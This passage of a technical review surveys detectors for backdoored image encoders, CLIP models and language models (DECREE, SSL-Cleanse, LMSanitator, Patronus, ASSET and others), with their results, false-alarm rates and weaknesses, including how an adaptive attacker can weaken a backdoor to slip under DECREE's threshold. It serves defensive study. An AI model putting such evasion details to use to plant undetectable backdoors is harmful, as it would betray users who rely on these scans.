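Feng and colleagues attribute these misses to text targets. An attacker who targets a word uses many captions at once, such as "a good photo of a truck" and "a blurry photo of a truck". These captions have different embeddings, so the triggered images spread around several points instead of gathering at a single point. This is plausible, since Carlini and Terzis measured a similarity of only 0.78 between triggered images in their own caption-based attack, and DECREE requires 0.99. But the "priority" and "truck" encoders also had many captions as targets, and DECREE detected all 24 of them. Some other factor must have made "one" harder to detect, or the three misses were partly bad luck.

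A slightly higher threshold would have caught the three encoders without flagging any clean ones in this group. But the defender would have to know that the attack used captions, or have clean CLIP encoders to set the threshold with.

### Time per scan

DECREE is also much faster than the classifier detectors. Feng and colleagues compared the detectors' average times, in minutes, on backdoored CIFAR-10 encoders with SVHN as the downstream task.

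| Encoder | Training a classifier | Neural Cleanse | ABS | DECREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 64.66 | 4.75 | 2.80 | 0.26 |
| ResNet34 | 63.99 | 9.71 | 5.52 | 0.33 |

DECREE took 16 to 20 seconds per encoder. Neural Cleanse and ABS took 11 to 29 times as long, and they need a trained classifier, which adds more than an hour if the defender doesn't already have one.

DECREE is faster than Neural Cleanse mostly because it runs fewer searches. On the ResNet18 classifier, Neural Cleanse spent about 28 seconds on each of SVHN's ten classes, less than twice as long as DECREE's single search. With 1,000 classes, the gap would be about a hundred times larger, because DECREE's time does not depend on the number of classes.

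These timings are for 32 × 32 images. ImageNet and CLIP encoders take inputs with 49 times as many pixels, so scanning one probably takes considerably longer than 20 seconds, but the paper gives no timings for them.

### How the test encoders were chosen

The high accuracy depends partly on which encoders Feng and colleagues included. For image targets, they kept only backdoored encoders with an ASR of at least 99% on the matching downstream task. Such a backdoor moves nearly every triggered image to the target, the behaviour DECREE searches for. The main test includes no image-target backdoor that works only half the time, though one would still be a serious problem for a user.

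For text targets, Feng and colleagues re-created the attack, because Carlini and Terzis had not released their code, and instead counted an encoder as backdoored if its z-score exceeded 2.5. This z-score, which Carlini and Terzis introduced, measures how much more similar two images with the trigger are than two images without it, in standard deviations. DECREE's search is designed to raise nearly the same quantity, so the selection favoured encoders on which DECREE had a good chance of succeeding. An encoder whose backdoor worked without making triggered images more similar to each other would not have qualified.

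The triggers were also very similar. In the examples Feng and colleagues show from every group, the trigger is a white square in the lower right corner, 10 × 10 pixels on small images and 24 × 24 on large ones. The separate tests with other colours, positions and textures used only CIFAR-10 encoders. DECREE assumes a fixed patch that works on all images, and it performs much worse on weak backdoors and on triggers that cover the whole picture.

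The accuracy figures are based on fewer clean encoders than they appear to be. The paper compares 111 backdoored encoders with 111 clean ones for each of three target datasets, but the clean encoders are the same each time, so the two false positives in each comparison are the same two encoders. The two CLIP groups may also share clean encoders, because the clean example from each has exactly the same mask size, 25,205.1. If all 12 clean CLIP encoders were used in both groups, the test had 99 different clean encoders.

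Even those 12 were not trained independently. OpenAI's training data is not public, so Feng and colleagues downloaded a CLIP encoder and fine-tuned it on ImageNet with SimCLR. Twelve variants of one encoder are likely to score alike, and we cannot tell from their scores how much clean CLIP-style models from different developers would vary. Every encoder in the test, including the CLIP variants, was a ResNet. Many CLIP models are vision transformers, and a threshold chosen for ResNets may not suit them.

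DECREE wrongly flagged two of 111 clean encoders, a false-positive rate of 1.8%. Suppose a site checks every encoder it distributes, and 100 of the 10,000 uploaded to it have a backdoor. At the rates in this test, DECREE would find about 99 of them and also flag about 178 of the 9,900 clean ones, so nearly two-thirds of its alarms would be false. The true false-positive rate could be quite different, since the estimate is based on only two false positives, both ResNet18 encoders trained on CIFAR-10.

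Trigger inversion is known to produce such false alarms. Jindal and colleagues point out that a search for a small trigger can instead find universal adversarial noise, a pattern that disrupts a network on almost any image even though nobody planted it. A clean encoder with an unusually small pattern of this kind would fall below DECREE's threshold.

DECREE also gives a defender less information about a backdoor than Neural Cleanse, which identifies the suspected target class when it flags a classifier. DECREE returns only a pattern and its size. A defender could stamp the pattern on some images and look for ordinary pictures with similar embeddings, which might reveal the target. With CLIP, the defender could also look for captions with similar embeddings. Feng and colleagues do not test whether this works.

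### Attack success against detectability

Feng and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows how DECREE works, and found a trade-off. As the average score of the backdoored encoders rose from 0.056 to 0.140, which is above the threshold, the ASR fell from 99.7% to 69.9% and accuracy on clean images fell by almost four points.

There should be some trade-off, because a backdoor that places triggered embeddings very close to its target also places them close to one another. If every triggered embedding has a similarity of at least c to the target, and c is positive, then any two of them have a similarity of at least 2c² − 1. With c = 0.99, that minimum is 0.96.

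DECREE is still vulnerable to such an attacker despite the trade-off. A trigger that works on 70% of images is dangerous, and DECREE would classify the average encoder with that success rate as clean. The experiment also covers only ResNet18 encoders trained on CIFAR-10, with a truck as the target and STL-10 as the downstream task, so the trade-off may be different in other settings.

### Similarity without a target in text encoders

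*Assimilation Matters* applies a similar idea to triggers in text, which DECREE does not handle. A text encoder splits a caption into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a vector for each. These vectors normally differ, but they become alike when the caption contains the trigger, because the encoder's attention shifts to the trigger and away from the other words. Their average similarity is then typically about 0.8.

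The paper's detector, AMDET, searches for this effect without a target caption. Gradient descent can't adjust words in small steps, so AMDET inserts an artificial vector near the start of each of 4,000 captions and optimises that instead. The goal is to make the token vectors of each caption similar to one another, and to move the caption's embedding away from both its original position and the embedding that a trusted reference model gives the same input.

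This search revealed the backdoor-like behaviour in OpenAI's official CLIP model. When the researchers passed the vector they found to an image generator, the generator produced nearly the same picture whatever the rest of the caption described. A clean encoder can therefore map unrelated inputs to the same region of its embedding space, much as a backdoored one does.

DECREE uses the size of the pattern to distinguish backdoored encoders from clean ones, but this doesn't work for an inserted vector, which takes up one position in the caption in both cases. AMDET instead uses the shape of the loss around the solution. The loss forms a smooth bowl around a planted backdoor but is irregular around a natural feature, so AMDET reports a backdoor only if at least 80% of its curvature measurements are positive. In a test with equal numbers of clean and backdoored CLIP models, it found about 91%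 of the backdoors, and roughly one in eight of its alarms was false.

Without the reference model, AMDET detected none of the backdoors in the comparison in *Assimilation Matters*. The paper uses the official CLIP model or an earlier version from the same family as the reference, and assumes that it is clean. A defender checking a fine-tuned copy of CLIP can easily get such a model, but there may be no trusted version to compare with an encoder trained from scratch.

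## Replacing the target label with clusters or fixed output vectors

DECREE computes one number per encoder and compares it with a fixed threshold. In SSL-Cleanse, Zheng and colleagues follow Neural Cleanse more closely. They cluster unlabelled images by their embeddings and treat each cluster as a class. A cluster's images give the trigger search a target, and the masks for the other clusters provide a baseline for normal mask size in that encoder.

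Text encoders need a different substitute for the target label because their triggers are words, which are hard to reconstruct. The detector LMSanitator therefore searches for the output a trigger produces rather than the trigger itself.

### Finding the clusters

Zheng and colleagues designed SSL-Cleanse for encoders trained on poisoned data, such as those attacked with SSL-Backdoor or CTRL. The defender passes a sample of unlabelled images through the encoder and groups the embeddings with K-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into K clusters around K centres. K-means can't choose K, so SSL-Cleanse tries a list of values and scores each grouping with the silhouette. For one image, the silhouette is

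s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the image's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. An image with a = 0.4 and b = 0.8 scores 0.5. The score is close to 1 for an image that sits well inside its cluster and negative for one that is closer to another cluster. Averaging over all images gives a score for each K.

SSL-Cleanse then uses an existing method called Kneedle to find the bend in the curve of these scores. Kneedle rescales the curve to run from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and picks the K at which the curve is furthest from the straight line between those two points. Noisy embeddings can shift the bend, so before applying Kneedle, SSL-Cleanse smooths the curve by averaging each score with its neighbours, for example over a window of three values.

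On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with about 127,000 training images, Kneedle finds 20 clusters without smoothing and 100 with it. Zheng and colleagues credit smoothing with a 30-point gain in detection accuracy, to 80%. Without it, accuracy would be 50%, no better than guessing in a test where half the encoders are backdoored.

They do not explain why a low cluster count harms detection so much, but mixed clusters are a likely reason. With 20 clusters for 100 classes, each cluster contains about five classes. The attacker's trigger moves images towards only one of those classes, so the triggered images no longer resemble a typical member of the cluster. The search then needs a larger pattern, so the target's cluster no longer stands out.

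A defender with an unfamiliar encoder can't check the estimated number of clusters against a known number of classes. There may be no single correct number, since dog photographs could reasonably form one cluster or a separate cluster for each breed. *DEFUSE* (2026) instead turns suspicious embeddings from self-supervised encoders back into images and checks whether their content is consistent.

### Two trigger searches per cluster

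For each cluster, SSL-Cleanse runs two searches. Both repeatedly draw a random image x from the cluster and a random image y from outside it, and stamp a pattern Δ on y through a mask m, as Neural Cleanse does. If y′ is the stamped image, the searches minimise

−sim(f(x), f(y′)) + λ · |m| and

−sim(f(x), f(y′)) + λ · |m · Δ|.

Both searches use the same first term, which rewards patterns that move images from outside the cluster towards it. The second term penalises the size of the mask in one search and the magnitude of the pattern in the other. The size test is for patches like SSL-Backdoor's, while the magnitude test is for faint whole-image triggers like CTRL's, which can't be detected by their area.

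In the formula Zheng and colleagues published, the magnitude penalty is zero wherever the pattern's value is zero, no matter how much of the image the mask replaces. If zero stands for black, the search can black out parts of a picture without increasing the penalty. This could produce misleadingly small magnitudes for some clusters, unless the code prevents it.

With K clusters, the searches produce K mask sizes and K magnitudes. SSL-Cleanse computes the Anomaly Index within each list and flags the encoder if any unusually small value has an index above 2. It also reports which cluster the suspicious trigger leads to, so the defender can look at that cluster's images to see what the target might be. On ImageNet-100, the scan runs 200 searches and takes about 20 minutes on two GPUs.

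The defender's images limit which targets the method can find. In the published tests, the target class was part of the pre-training data and could form its own cluster. Zheng and colleagues did not test targets outside that data, such as the traffic signs and digits that Feng and colleagues used with CIFAR-10 encoders.

### Results on 1,200 encoders

Zheng and colleagues tested 600 backdoored and 600 clean encoders, all ResNet18 networks. For each combination of dataset and attack, they trained 50 backdoored and 50 clean encoders with each of three methods (BYOL, SimCLR and MoCo v2). The table adds up the results for the three methods, and its last column gives the range between them.

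| Pre-training data | Attack | Backdoored encoders found | Clean encoders flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SSL-Backdoor | 99 of 150 | 14 of 150 | 76–80% |
| CIFAR-10 | CTRL | 112 of 150 | 14 of 150 | 82–84% |
| ImageNet-100 | SSL-Backdoor | 108 of 150 | 22 of 150 | 77–80% |
| ImageNet-100 | CTRL | 131 of 150 | 24 of 150 | 84–88% |

SSL-Cleanse classified 81.3% of the encoders correctly. It found 450 of the 600 backdoored encoders (75%) and wrongly flagged 74 of the 600 clean ones (12%). These backdoors are much harder to detect than those in DECREE's main test, where nearly every triggered image reached the target. In nine of the 12 settings here, the trigger worked on fewer than half of the images.

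SSL-Cleanse found more of CTRL's backdoors in ImageNet-100 encoders than in CIFAR-10 encoders, even though the attack was weaker there. CTRL's triggers worked on only 36% to 45% of images with the ImageNet-100 encoders, compared with 60% to 82% with the CIFAR-10 encoders.

The number of clusters may explain this. A hundred masks give a more reliable estimate of the normal size than ten do, which should make a real outlier easier to recognise. But more masks also make false alarms more likely, as with long lists of captions. False alarms rose from 4 or 5 per 50 clean encoders on CIFAR-10 to 7 or 8 on ImageNet-100.

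The CIFAR-10 figure may be too low. For CTRL with BYOL training, the main results show 4 false alarms among 50 clean encoders, but a separate experiment, apparently with the same set-up, shows 8.

### What an alarm means when backdoors are rare

Most of DECREE's alarms would be false on a site where 1 encoder in 100 is backdoored, and SSL-Cleanse flags clean encoders far more often. Suppose that a scanner performs as well on such a site as SSL-Cleanse did against CTRL on ImageNet-100, finding 87% of backdoors and flagging 16% of clean encoders. Among the flagged encoders, the share with a backdoor is

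0.87 × 0.01 / (0.87 × 0.01 + 0.16 × 0.99) ≈ 0.052,

or about 5%. For a site with 10,000 encoders, the scanner would find 87 of the 100 backdoored ones and flag 1,584 clean ones as well. In the published test, where half of the encoders were backdoored, 131 of the 155 flagged encoders (85%) really had a backdoor.

The result hardly changes with the averages over all settings, a 75% detection rate and a 12% false-alarm rate. About 6% of flagged encoders would be backdoored. The false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1% for half of the alarms to be real. Tests with 50 clean encoders per setting are too small to show whether a scanner meets that standard.

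Passing the scan is more informative. Of the 8,329 encoders that pass in this example, 13 have a backdoor, so the risk falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 640. A user with several similar encoders to choose from could avoid the flagged ones.

Repairing flagged encoders may also be faster than investigating them. In about seven minutes, SSL-Cleanse can fine-tune an encoder so that images with the reconstructed trigger get the same embeddings as clean ones. Attack success rates, which had ranged from 32% to 82%, fell below 2% in every setting, and accuracy dropped by about one point on average. Zheng and colleagues do not report how the repair affects clean encoders flagged by mistake, which would be most of the encoders a site repaired.

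A site could also skip the scan and apply backdoor removal to every encoder. In *Rethinking the Necessity of Labels in Backdoor Removal*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2023) use a contrastive loss to alter unlabelled images until they mimic triggered ones, then fine-tune the encoder to resist the altered images. They report that this works about as well as methods that use labels, or better.

### Why word triggers are harder to reconstruct

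Gradient descent can't change words in small steps the way it changes pixels. Trying every combination is impractical, since a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion three-token triggers.

A detector can adjust the vectors that represent the tokens instead, but the result usually matches no real token. *LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023) describes an older detector, PICCOLO, that avoids this by optimising a probability for each word in a list. Like Neural Cleanse, PICCOLO needs a classifier and a target class.

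Wei and colleagues tested PICCOLO on 12 backdoored language models, each with six triggers. They gave every model a classifier head for sorting news articles into four topics and ran 20 searches per model. Only eight of the 240 searches converged, and none found a real trigger. They had removed a PICCOLO step that assumes the backdoor is in the classifier head, so the test doesn't show how the complete method would perform.

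### Searching for the output instead

LMSanitator looks for task-agnostic backdoors, which an attacker plants in a pre-trained language model to affect whatever task the user later trains it for. Each trigger makes the model produce nearly the same output vector for any sentence that contains it, and the user's classifier head then assigns that vector a label. The attacker doesn't know which label, so they often plant several triggers, each with its own vector.

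Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Patronus*, measured the effect in BERT, a widely used text encoder. The figures are average cosine similarities.

| Sentences compared | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Two clean sentences | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Two sentences with the trigger | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| A clean sentence and one with the trigger | 0.97 | 0.08 |

In the backdoored model, the trigger makes sentences resemble each other and moves them far from clean ones. In the clean model, the same word changes almost nothing. LMSanitator searches for both effects at once. It inserts a few adjustable vectors, seven by default, at a random place in each sentence and changes them to minimise

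L = −λ₁ · D + λ₂ · V + λ₃ · P.

D is the distance between the model's outputs with and without the inserted vectors, V is the variety among the outputs for different sentences, and P is large when the outputs approach a vector found in an earlier search. The constants λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ weight the three terms. The inserted vectors don't have to match any word, because the defender wants only the output vector they produce.

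The search often fails on a single attempt. On RoBERTa-large, one of the bigger models tested, it converged about once in 20 tries when the model contained one trigger. LMSanitator therefore restarts the search 30 times from different points. It discards a result if the inserted vectors have values outside the range of real word vectors, or if the outputs still vary from sentence to sentence, as can happen in clean models. It flags the model if any output vector remains.

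This requires about 2,000 clean sentences but no labels, classifier head or target class. But the settings vary by architecture, and Wei and colleagues tuned them on backdoored models they had made themselves, five per architecture.

### How well LMSanitator works

Wei and colleagues tested LMSanitator on 480 backdoored and 480 clean models.

| Model | Backdoored models missed | Clean models flagged | Accuracy |
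|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 27 of 120 | 8 of 120 | 85.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 0 of 120 | 13 of 120 | 94.6% |
| BERT-large | 8 of 120 | 8 of 120 | 93.3% |
| BERT-base | 5 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 97.9% |

Accuracy was 92.8%, with 8% of the backdoored models missed and 6% of the clean ones flagged. If 1 model in 100 had a backdoor, only about 13% of the flagged models would be backdoored, compared with 5% for SSL-Cleanse. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain because all the clean models are fine-tuned versions of four originals.

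Most of the misses were on RoBERTa-large. Wei and colleagues say larger models are harder to search and recommend more restarts for them. Each model had six triggers, which made the test easier because finding one was enough. When each model had only one trigger, LMSanitator detected 77% to 80% of backdoored RoBERTa-large models and at least 97% of the others.

A longer search can recover most of the planted vectors. With 1,000 restarts per model, the search found 239 of the 252 vectors in 42 backdoored models. Wei and colleagues also searched two backdoored models that other researchers had published on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and found 11 of the 12 vectors.

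LMSanitator works less well when the triggered outputs are scattered. In one group of such models, the triggers caused errors on 78% of sentences, and LMSanitator detected half of the models. In a more scattered group, the triggers caused errors on 41% of sentences, and LMSanitator detected 3% of the models. The attacker had lost control over the result in this second group, because a trigger produced its intended topic only 18% of the time, less than the 25% expected by chance with four topics. The less scattered group is the greater concern because its triggers still caused many errors and half of its models passed the scan.

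### Replies and later methods

LMSanitator can also use the vectors it found while scanning to check sentences when the model is in use. It flags a sentence if at least 80% of the numbers in the model's output have the same sign as the corresponding numbers in a stored vector, then removes words until the output no longer matches. This check relies on prompt tuning, in which the user trains a few additional parameters and leaves the language model unchanged.

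Zhao and colleagues object that ordinary fine-tuning changes the model's outputs, so the stored vectors may no longer match. This applies to checking sentences after fine-tuning, but a defender can still scan the downloaded model first.

Their own detector, Patronus, searches for the trigger words, which stay the same when the model changes. It looks for several triggers at once, so that sentences with the same candidate trigger get similar outputs and sentences with different ones get different outputs. To improve a candidate t, it chooses the replacement word w that minimises

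(e_w − e_t) · ∇L,

where e_w and e_t are the vectors for the two words and ∇L is the gradient of the search's loss. This estimates how much each replacement would lower the loss without running the model on every word in the vocabulary.

Zhao and colleagues report that Patronus detected at least 98.3% of backdoors in tests on 15 language models and nine tasks. That figure does not account for false alarms, so it can't be compared directly with LMSanitator's 92.8% accuracy.

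Patronus uses a list of 7,000 words to handle words that consist of several tokens, but a trigger outside such a list is hard to find. *CSO-LLM* (2026), for example, excludes PICCOLO from its tests with the trigger "mb" because "mb" isn't in PICCOLO's list. CSO-LLM's search chooses among tokens directly and recovered triggers far better than the methods it was compared with, especially the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously".

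That improves on earlier work, since *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out that several previous methods reconstructed triggers without showing that these were the real ones. But both papers study language models that give a particular response to the trigger, which an encoder on its own doesn't do.

For CLIP-style text encoders, the method closest to LMSanitator is AMDET, which also optimises an inserted vector. Its results vary more than one would expect from its average. *Assimilation Matters* reports a further test on CLIP, with the same thresholds, in which one in four alarms was false instead of one in eight. On SigLIP, a similar model, AMDET raised no false alarms but missed about a fifth of the backdoors.

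*LT-Defense* runs a small set of clean examples through the model instead of performing a search. It uses two measurements to look for the shift towards the attack's targets that poisoned training data causes. The paper reports 98% accuracy on 1,440 models with task-agnostic backdoors, in less than 1% of the time that earlier methods need. If errors were equally common among clean and backdoored models, and 1 model in 100 had a backdoor, about a third of the models it flagged would be backdoored.

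## Detection without the pre-training data

DECREE and SSL-Cleanse don't need labels, but both need images, and in most of their published tests those images came from the encoder's pre-training data. Someone who downloads an encoder often can't get that data. OpenAI, for example, has not released the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP.

How much the lack of pre-training data matters depends on what the defender needs it for. Trigger inversion needs clean images to stamp with candidate patterns. MNTD needs data to train its comparison models. Other tools search the training set for poisoned examples. Substitute images can work for trigger inversion and perhaps for training comparison models, but they can't help find poisoned examples in a dataset the defender doesn't have.

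### Substitute images for trigger inversion

Feng and colleagues argue that DECREE's search should be able to find a backdoor using any images, because the backdoor links the trigger to a target embedding whatever the image shows. To test this, they ran DECREE with STL-10 images on encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10, with targets from GTSRB and SVHN. They report that clean and backdoored encoders remained clearly separate, but they plot the scores without giving an accuracy figure.

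STL-10 is an easy substitute because its ten classes of animals and vehicles closely resemble those of CIFAR-10. Feng and colleagues also count their CLIP results as evidence, since they didn't have CLIP's training data. DECREE found 69 of the 72 backdoored CLIP encoders and flagged no clean ones. But Feng and colleagues had fine-tuned all these encoders on ImageNet before the test. If they also used ImageNet pictures for the scan, the encoders had already been trained on that kind of image.

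The argument also covers only backdoored encoders. A clean encoder passes DECREE because making its embeddings similar takes a large pattern, but the size needed depends partly on the images. CIFAR-10 images start with an average similarity of about 0.22 and have to reach 0.99. Suppose a defender used chest X-rays instead, and an encoder trained on animals and vehicles gave them an average similarity of 0.9. A much smaller pattern might then be enough, and its size could fall below the threshold even though the encoder is clean. This example is invented, but a defender can check for the problem by measuring the substitute images' similarity before the scan. If it is high, a more varied set would be safer.

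DECREE's average score for backdoored encoders fell only slightly with fewer images, from 0.037 with 1,000 to 0.035 with 100 and 0.034 with 50. This makes sense because it is easier to make the embeddings of fewer images similar. The same effect in clean encoders would increase the risk of false alarms. If the score of the clean ImageNet encoder that scored 0.111 also fell by 8%, it would be 0.102, just above the threshold of 0.1.

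SSL-Cleanse depends more on the amount of data. Zheng and colleagues varied the share of the training images the defender had, using CTRL backdoors and BYOL training. Each row covers 50 backdoored and 50 clean encoders.

| Pre-training data | Share available to the defender | Accuracy | Backdoored encoders missed | Clean encoders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 80% | 12 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
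| CIFAR-10 | 8% | 79% | 13 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 71% | 22 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| ImageNet-100 | 10% | 85% | 7 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| ImageNet-100 | 8% | 83% | 10 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| ImageNet-100 | 5% | 82% | 12 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

On CIFAR-10, detection accuracy fell from 80% to 71% when the share of the data dropped from 10% to 5%. The whole loss came from missed backdoors, which rose from 12 to 22. Chance probably doesn't explain all of the drop, because the detector missed 14 backdoors in the main results, in what appears to be the same test with 10% of the data.

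The number of images per class doesn't explain the fall either. Five per cent of CIFAR-10 is 2,500 images, or about 250 per class. On ImageNet-100, the same share gives about 64 per class, yet accuracy fell by three points. The 2,500 images are also 50 times DECREE's smallest sample, although the two tests involve different attacks and measure different things.

DECREE uses its images only to carry the candidate pattern, while SSL-Cleanse also gets its possible targets from them, because it tests each cluster of images as a class. If the backdoor's target is airplanes and the defender has only street photographs, no cluster corresponds to the target. Zheng and colleagues say that the defender's images may differ from the training set, but their reported experiments use the training set. CLIP-Inspector did almost as well with unrelated images, but it takes its targets from a list of class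 names rather than from the images.

One advantage of substitute data is that it is less likely to contain the trigger than the original training data. If an attacker has poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, a random sample of 5,000 training images will include about 50 poisoned ones.

### Comparison models

MNTD learns to recognise backdoored models from example models, so the defender needs data to train those examples. Encoders learn without labels, which should make their training data easier to replace than a classifier's. However, the published test on encoders used some of the original data rather than a substitute, and MNTD still failed.

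In that test, Jia and colleagues gave the defender 2% of the pre-training data, or 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, to build 200 clean and 200 backdoored shadow encoders. The meta-classifiers' average accuracy on six suspect encoders was 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.17.

Each of the six suspect encoders counts for 0.167 of the accuracy, so a typical meta-classifier was about one encoder away from getting half of them right. Guessing by coin toss would give accuracies with a standard deviation of 0.20, so the result looks much like guessing.

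The small amount of data may have hurt detection, but Xu and colleagues got good results on classifiers with 2% of the data and inaccurate shadow models. The other possible cause is that embeddings from different encoders don't share a coordinate system.

Describing each encoder by the similarities between its embeddings might avoid this problem, because rotating the embedding space doesn't change those similarities. Ten query images would give 45 pairwise similarities. DECREE's success suggests that such similarities contain useful information about backdoors, but DECREE also optimises a trigger, which a method using fixed queries would not do.

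#### The cost of the full recipe

Applying the original MNTD recipe to encoders would mean training 2,048 backdoored encoders and as many clean ones. At 48 hours each, the backdoored encoders would take one machine about 11.2 years, or a hundred machines 41 days. The clean encoders would roughly double that time if they took as long to train. Even 200 backdoored encoders would take one machine 400 days.

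The recipe is impractical for larger encoders. The largest vision transformer among OpenAI's 2021 CLIP models took 12 days to train on 256 GPUs, or about 74,000 GPU-hours. Training 2,048 models of that size would take about 17,000 GPU-years.

Fine-tuning an existing encoder takes much less compute than training a new one. Jia and colleagues made their backdoored shadow encoders by fine-tuning, so they had to train only the 200 clean ones from scratch.

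Variants of one encoder have a lot in common, so a meta-classifier trained on them may not work on an encoder from another developer. But the similarity could help if the suspect is a modified copy of a public model. A defender could fine-tune the public model to make the comparison set, and all the encoders would probably still have similar coordinates. This looks like the most promising setting for MNTD on encoders, although Jia and colleagues tested only suspects trained from scratch and backdoored copies of those encoders.

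### Searching the training set for poison

Feng and colleagues point out that a defender with the whole pre-training set could train a new encoder instead of scanning the old one. But the new encoder would be clean only if the data were clean, and an attacker who poisons web images puts the backdoor in the data. Several tools therefore search the training set for examples that are likely to be poisoned, so that the developer can remove them.

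#### ASSET

Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, assume that the developer has the complete training set and a small collection of clean images, 1,000 in their experiments. The clean images need no labels. ASSET trains a separate network, the detector, by alternating between two steps:

1. Lower a loss on the clean images.
2. Raise the same loss on the training set, which contains both clean and poisoned images.

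Clean images in the training set resemble those in the clean collection, so the two steps roughly cancel out for them. Poisoned images are affected mainly by the second step and end up with a high loss.

The loss has to work without labels, so ASSET uses the variance of the detector's k outputs,

L(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ (fᵢ(x) − f̄(x))²,

where f̄(x) is their average. An image with outputs of 2, 2 and 2 has a loss of 0, while one with outputs of 6, 0 and 0 has a loss of 8. After training, clean images should have nearly equal outputs and poisoned ones very unequal outputs.

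The method becomes unreliable when poison is rare, because the second step then acts almost entirely on clean images. ASSET therefore trains a small network to distinguish a batch of training images from a batch of clean ones, using features from a model trained on the poisoned data. The training images that this network separates most confidently are the most likely to be poisoned, so ASSET raises the loss only on those in the second step.

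To set the final cut-off, ASSET fits a normal distribution to the half of the training images with the lowest losses and removes images that are very unlikely under it. This assumes that the attacker has poisoned at most half of the data.

Pan and colleagues adapted earlier detection methods to self-supervised learning and found that each had an average detection rate below 26%. They report that ASSET's average was 69.3% higher than the best earlier method's. If they mean percentage points, as seems likely, ASSET found up to about 95% of the poisoned images. They left CLIP out of these tests because its training also involves text.

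They also give a theoretical reason to expect that detection is possible. By Le Cam's bound, a standard result in statistics, the lowest error any detector can achieve is ½(1 − TV), where TV measures how much the distributions of poisoned and ordinary images differ, from 0 to 1. If poisoned images never occur among ordinary ones, TV is 1 and the lowest error is zero, so a perfect detector exists. The bound does not show that ASSET or any other method will find it.

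*Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) presents PatchSearch, a defense for encoders trained on data poisoned with visible patches. Zheng and colleagues group it with ASSET as a tool that identifies poisoned samples in a training set, which is a different task from scanning a finished encoder.

#### Outliers among CLIP's training pairs

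Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* that ordinary outlier detection works well for CLIP. The developer trains a CLIP model on the untrusted data and computes an embedding for every image. The developer then draws random batches of 1,024 images and measures how isolated each image is within its batch.

The simplest measure is d_k(q), the distance from image q to its k-th nearest neighbour. In a dataset with 0.01% poison, the other 1,023 images in a poisoned image's batch are all clean about 90% of the time. The poisoned image lies far from them, so d_k is large. A refinement called the simplified local outlier factor compares this distance with the same distance for each neighbour:

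SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σₒ d_k(q) / d_k(o), for the k nearest neighbours o of q.

If d_k is 0.9 for an image and 0.3 for each of its neighbours, the score is 3. An image in an evenly filled region scores about 1. Another version, dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO), raises each ratio to a power that depends on the geometry around the neighbour.

Huang and colleagues tested these scores on CC3M, a public collection of captioned web images. The table gives some of their AUROCs. Cognitive Distillation and SafeCLIP are earlier methods. "Truthful captions" means the poisoned images kept captions that already named the target, and "blended" means a trigger that covers the whole image.

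| Image encoder | Trigger | Cognitive Distillation | SafeCLIP | d_k | DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Patch | 0.972 | 0.834 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| ResNet-50 | Patch, truthful captions | 0.487 | 0.469 | 0.968 | 0.971 |
| ViT-B/16 | Patch | 0.084 | 0.859 | 0.985 | 0.953 |
| ViT-B/16 | Patch, truthful captions | 0.503 | 0.442 | 0.692 | 0.708 |
| ViT-B/16 | Blended | 0.964 | 0.476 | 0.997 | 0.845 |

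The outlier scores are less reliable with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. They are least reliable for a backdoor that worked on only 19% of images, so this case is not very alarming. Huang and colleagues recommend searching with a ResNet-50 model and then training any other encoder on the cleaned data.

The search took 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, while two older methods took 4.1 to 11.2 hours on the same hardware. Training the model that supplies the embeddings takes far more compute, about 100 GPU-hours.

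When Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retrained a ResNet-50 model, attack success fell below 1% for most triggers and was slightly higher for two others. Removing 1% was enough for the patch trigger.

Almost all the discarded pairs were clean. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, about 230 of Huang and colleagues' 2.3 million pairs are poisoned, while a 10% cut removes 230,000. An encoder scanner with that many false alarms would be useless, but a training set can lose many clean pairs without much harm. Accuracy hardly changed after the cut, partly because some of the outliers were junk, such as placeholders reading "this image is no longer available".

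#### Searching during training

Zhu, Jin and colleagues, in *DIFT* (2026), search for poisoned images while the encoder is still training. They look for images that are unusually close to their neighbours, which appears to be the opposite of the signal in CLIP. This is probably because they poison 1% of the data and compare each image with the whole training set. On CIFAR-10, each poisoned image therefore has about 500 others to cluster with, whereas a poisoned image in a batch of 1,024 CLIP images is often the only one.

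This can't be the full explanation, because Huang and colleagues report that their scores also work at poisoning rates up to 10%, where a batch would contain about 100 poisoned images.

DIFT starts by selecting the images in the densest regions as suspects. Ordinary images can also cluster tightly, so it drops any suspects that are close to known clean images of some class. It repeats this selection after each epoch, keeping only the images selected every time, until the set stops changing. It then adds other images with similar embeddings, fine-tunes the encoder to spread the suspected images apart, and continues training on the rest.

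On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, DIFT reduced CTRL's attack success rate from 99.0% to 2.0% and lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. A simpler density-based filter followed by retraining left the attack success rate at 47.4%. On ImageNet-100, DIFT reduced the attack success rate from 49.1% to 5.3%, but accuracy fell from 50.2% to 45.9%.

Finding the poisoned images did not remove the backdoor, because the encoder had already learned from them. Without the fine-tuning step, attack success on CIFAR-10 remained at 86.4%. DIFT also needs ten clean images from each class, so the developer must know the classes and have labelled examples, neither of which self-supervised training requires.

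### What someone with only the weights can do

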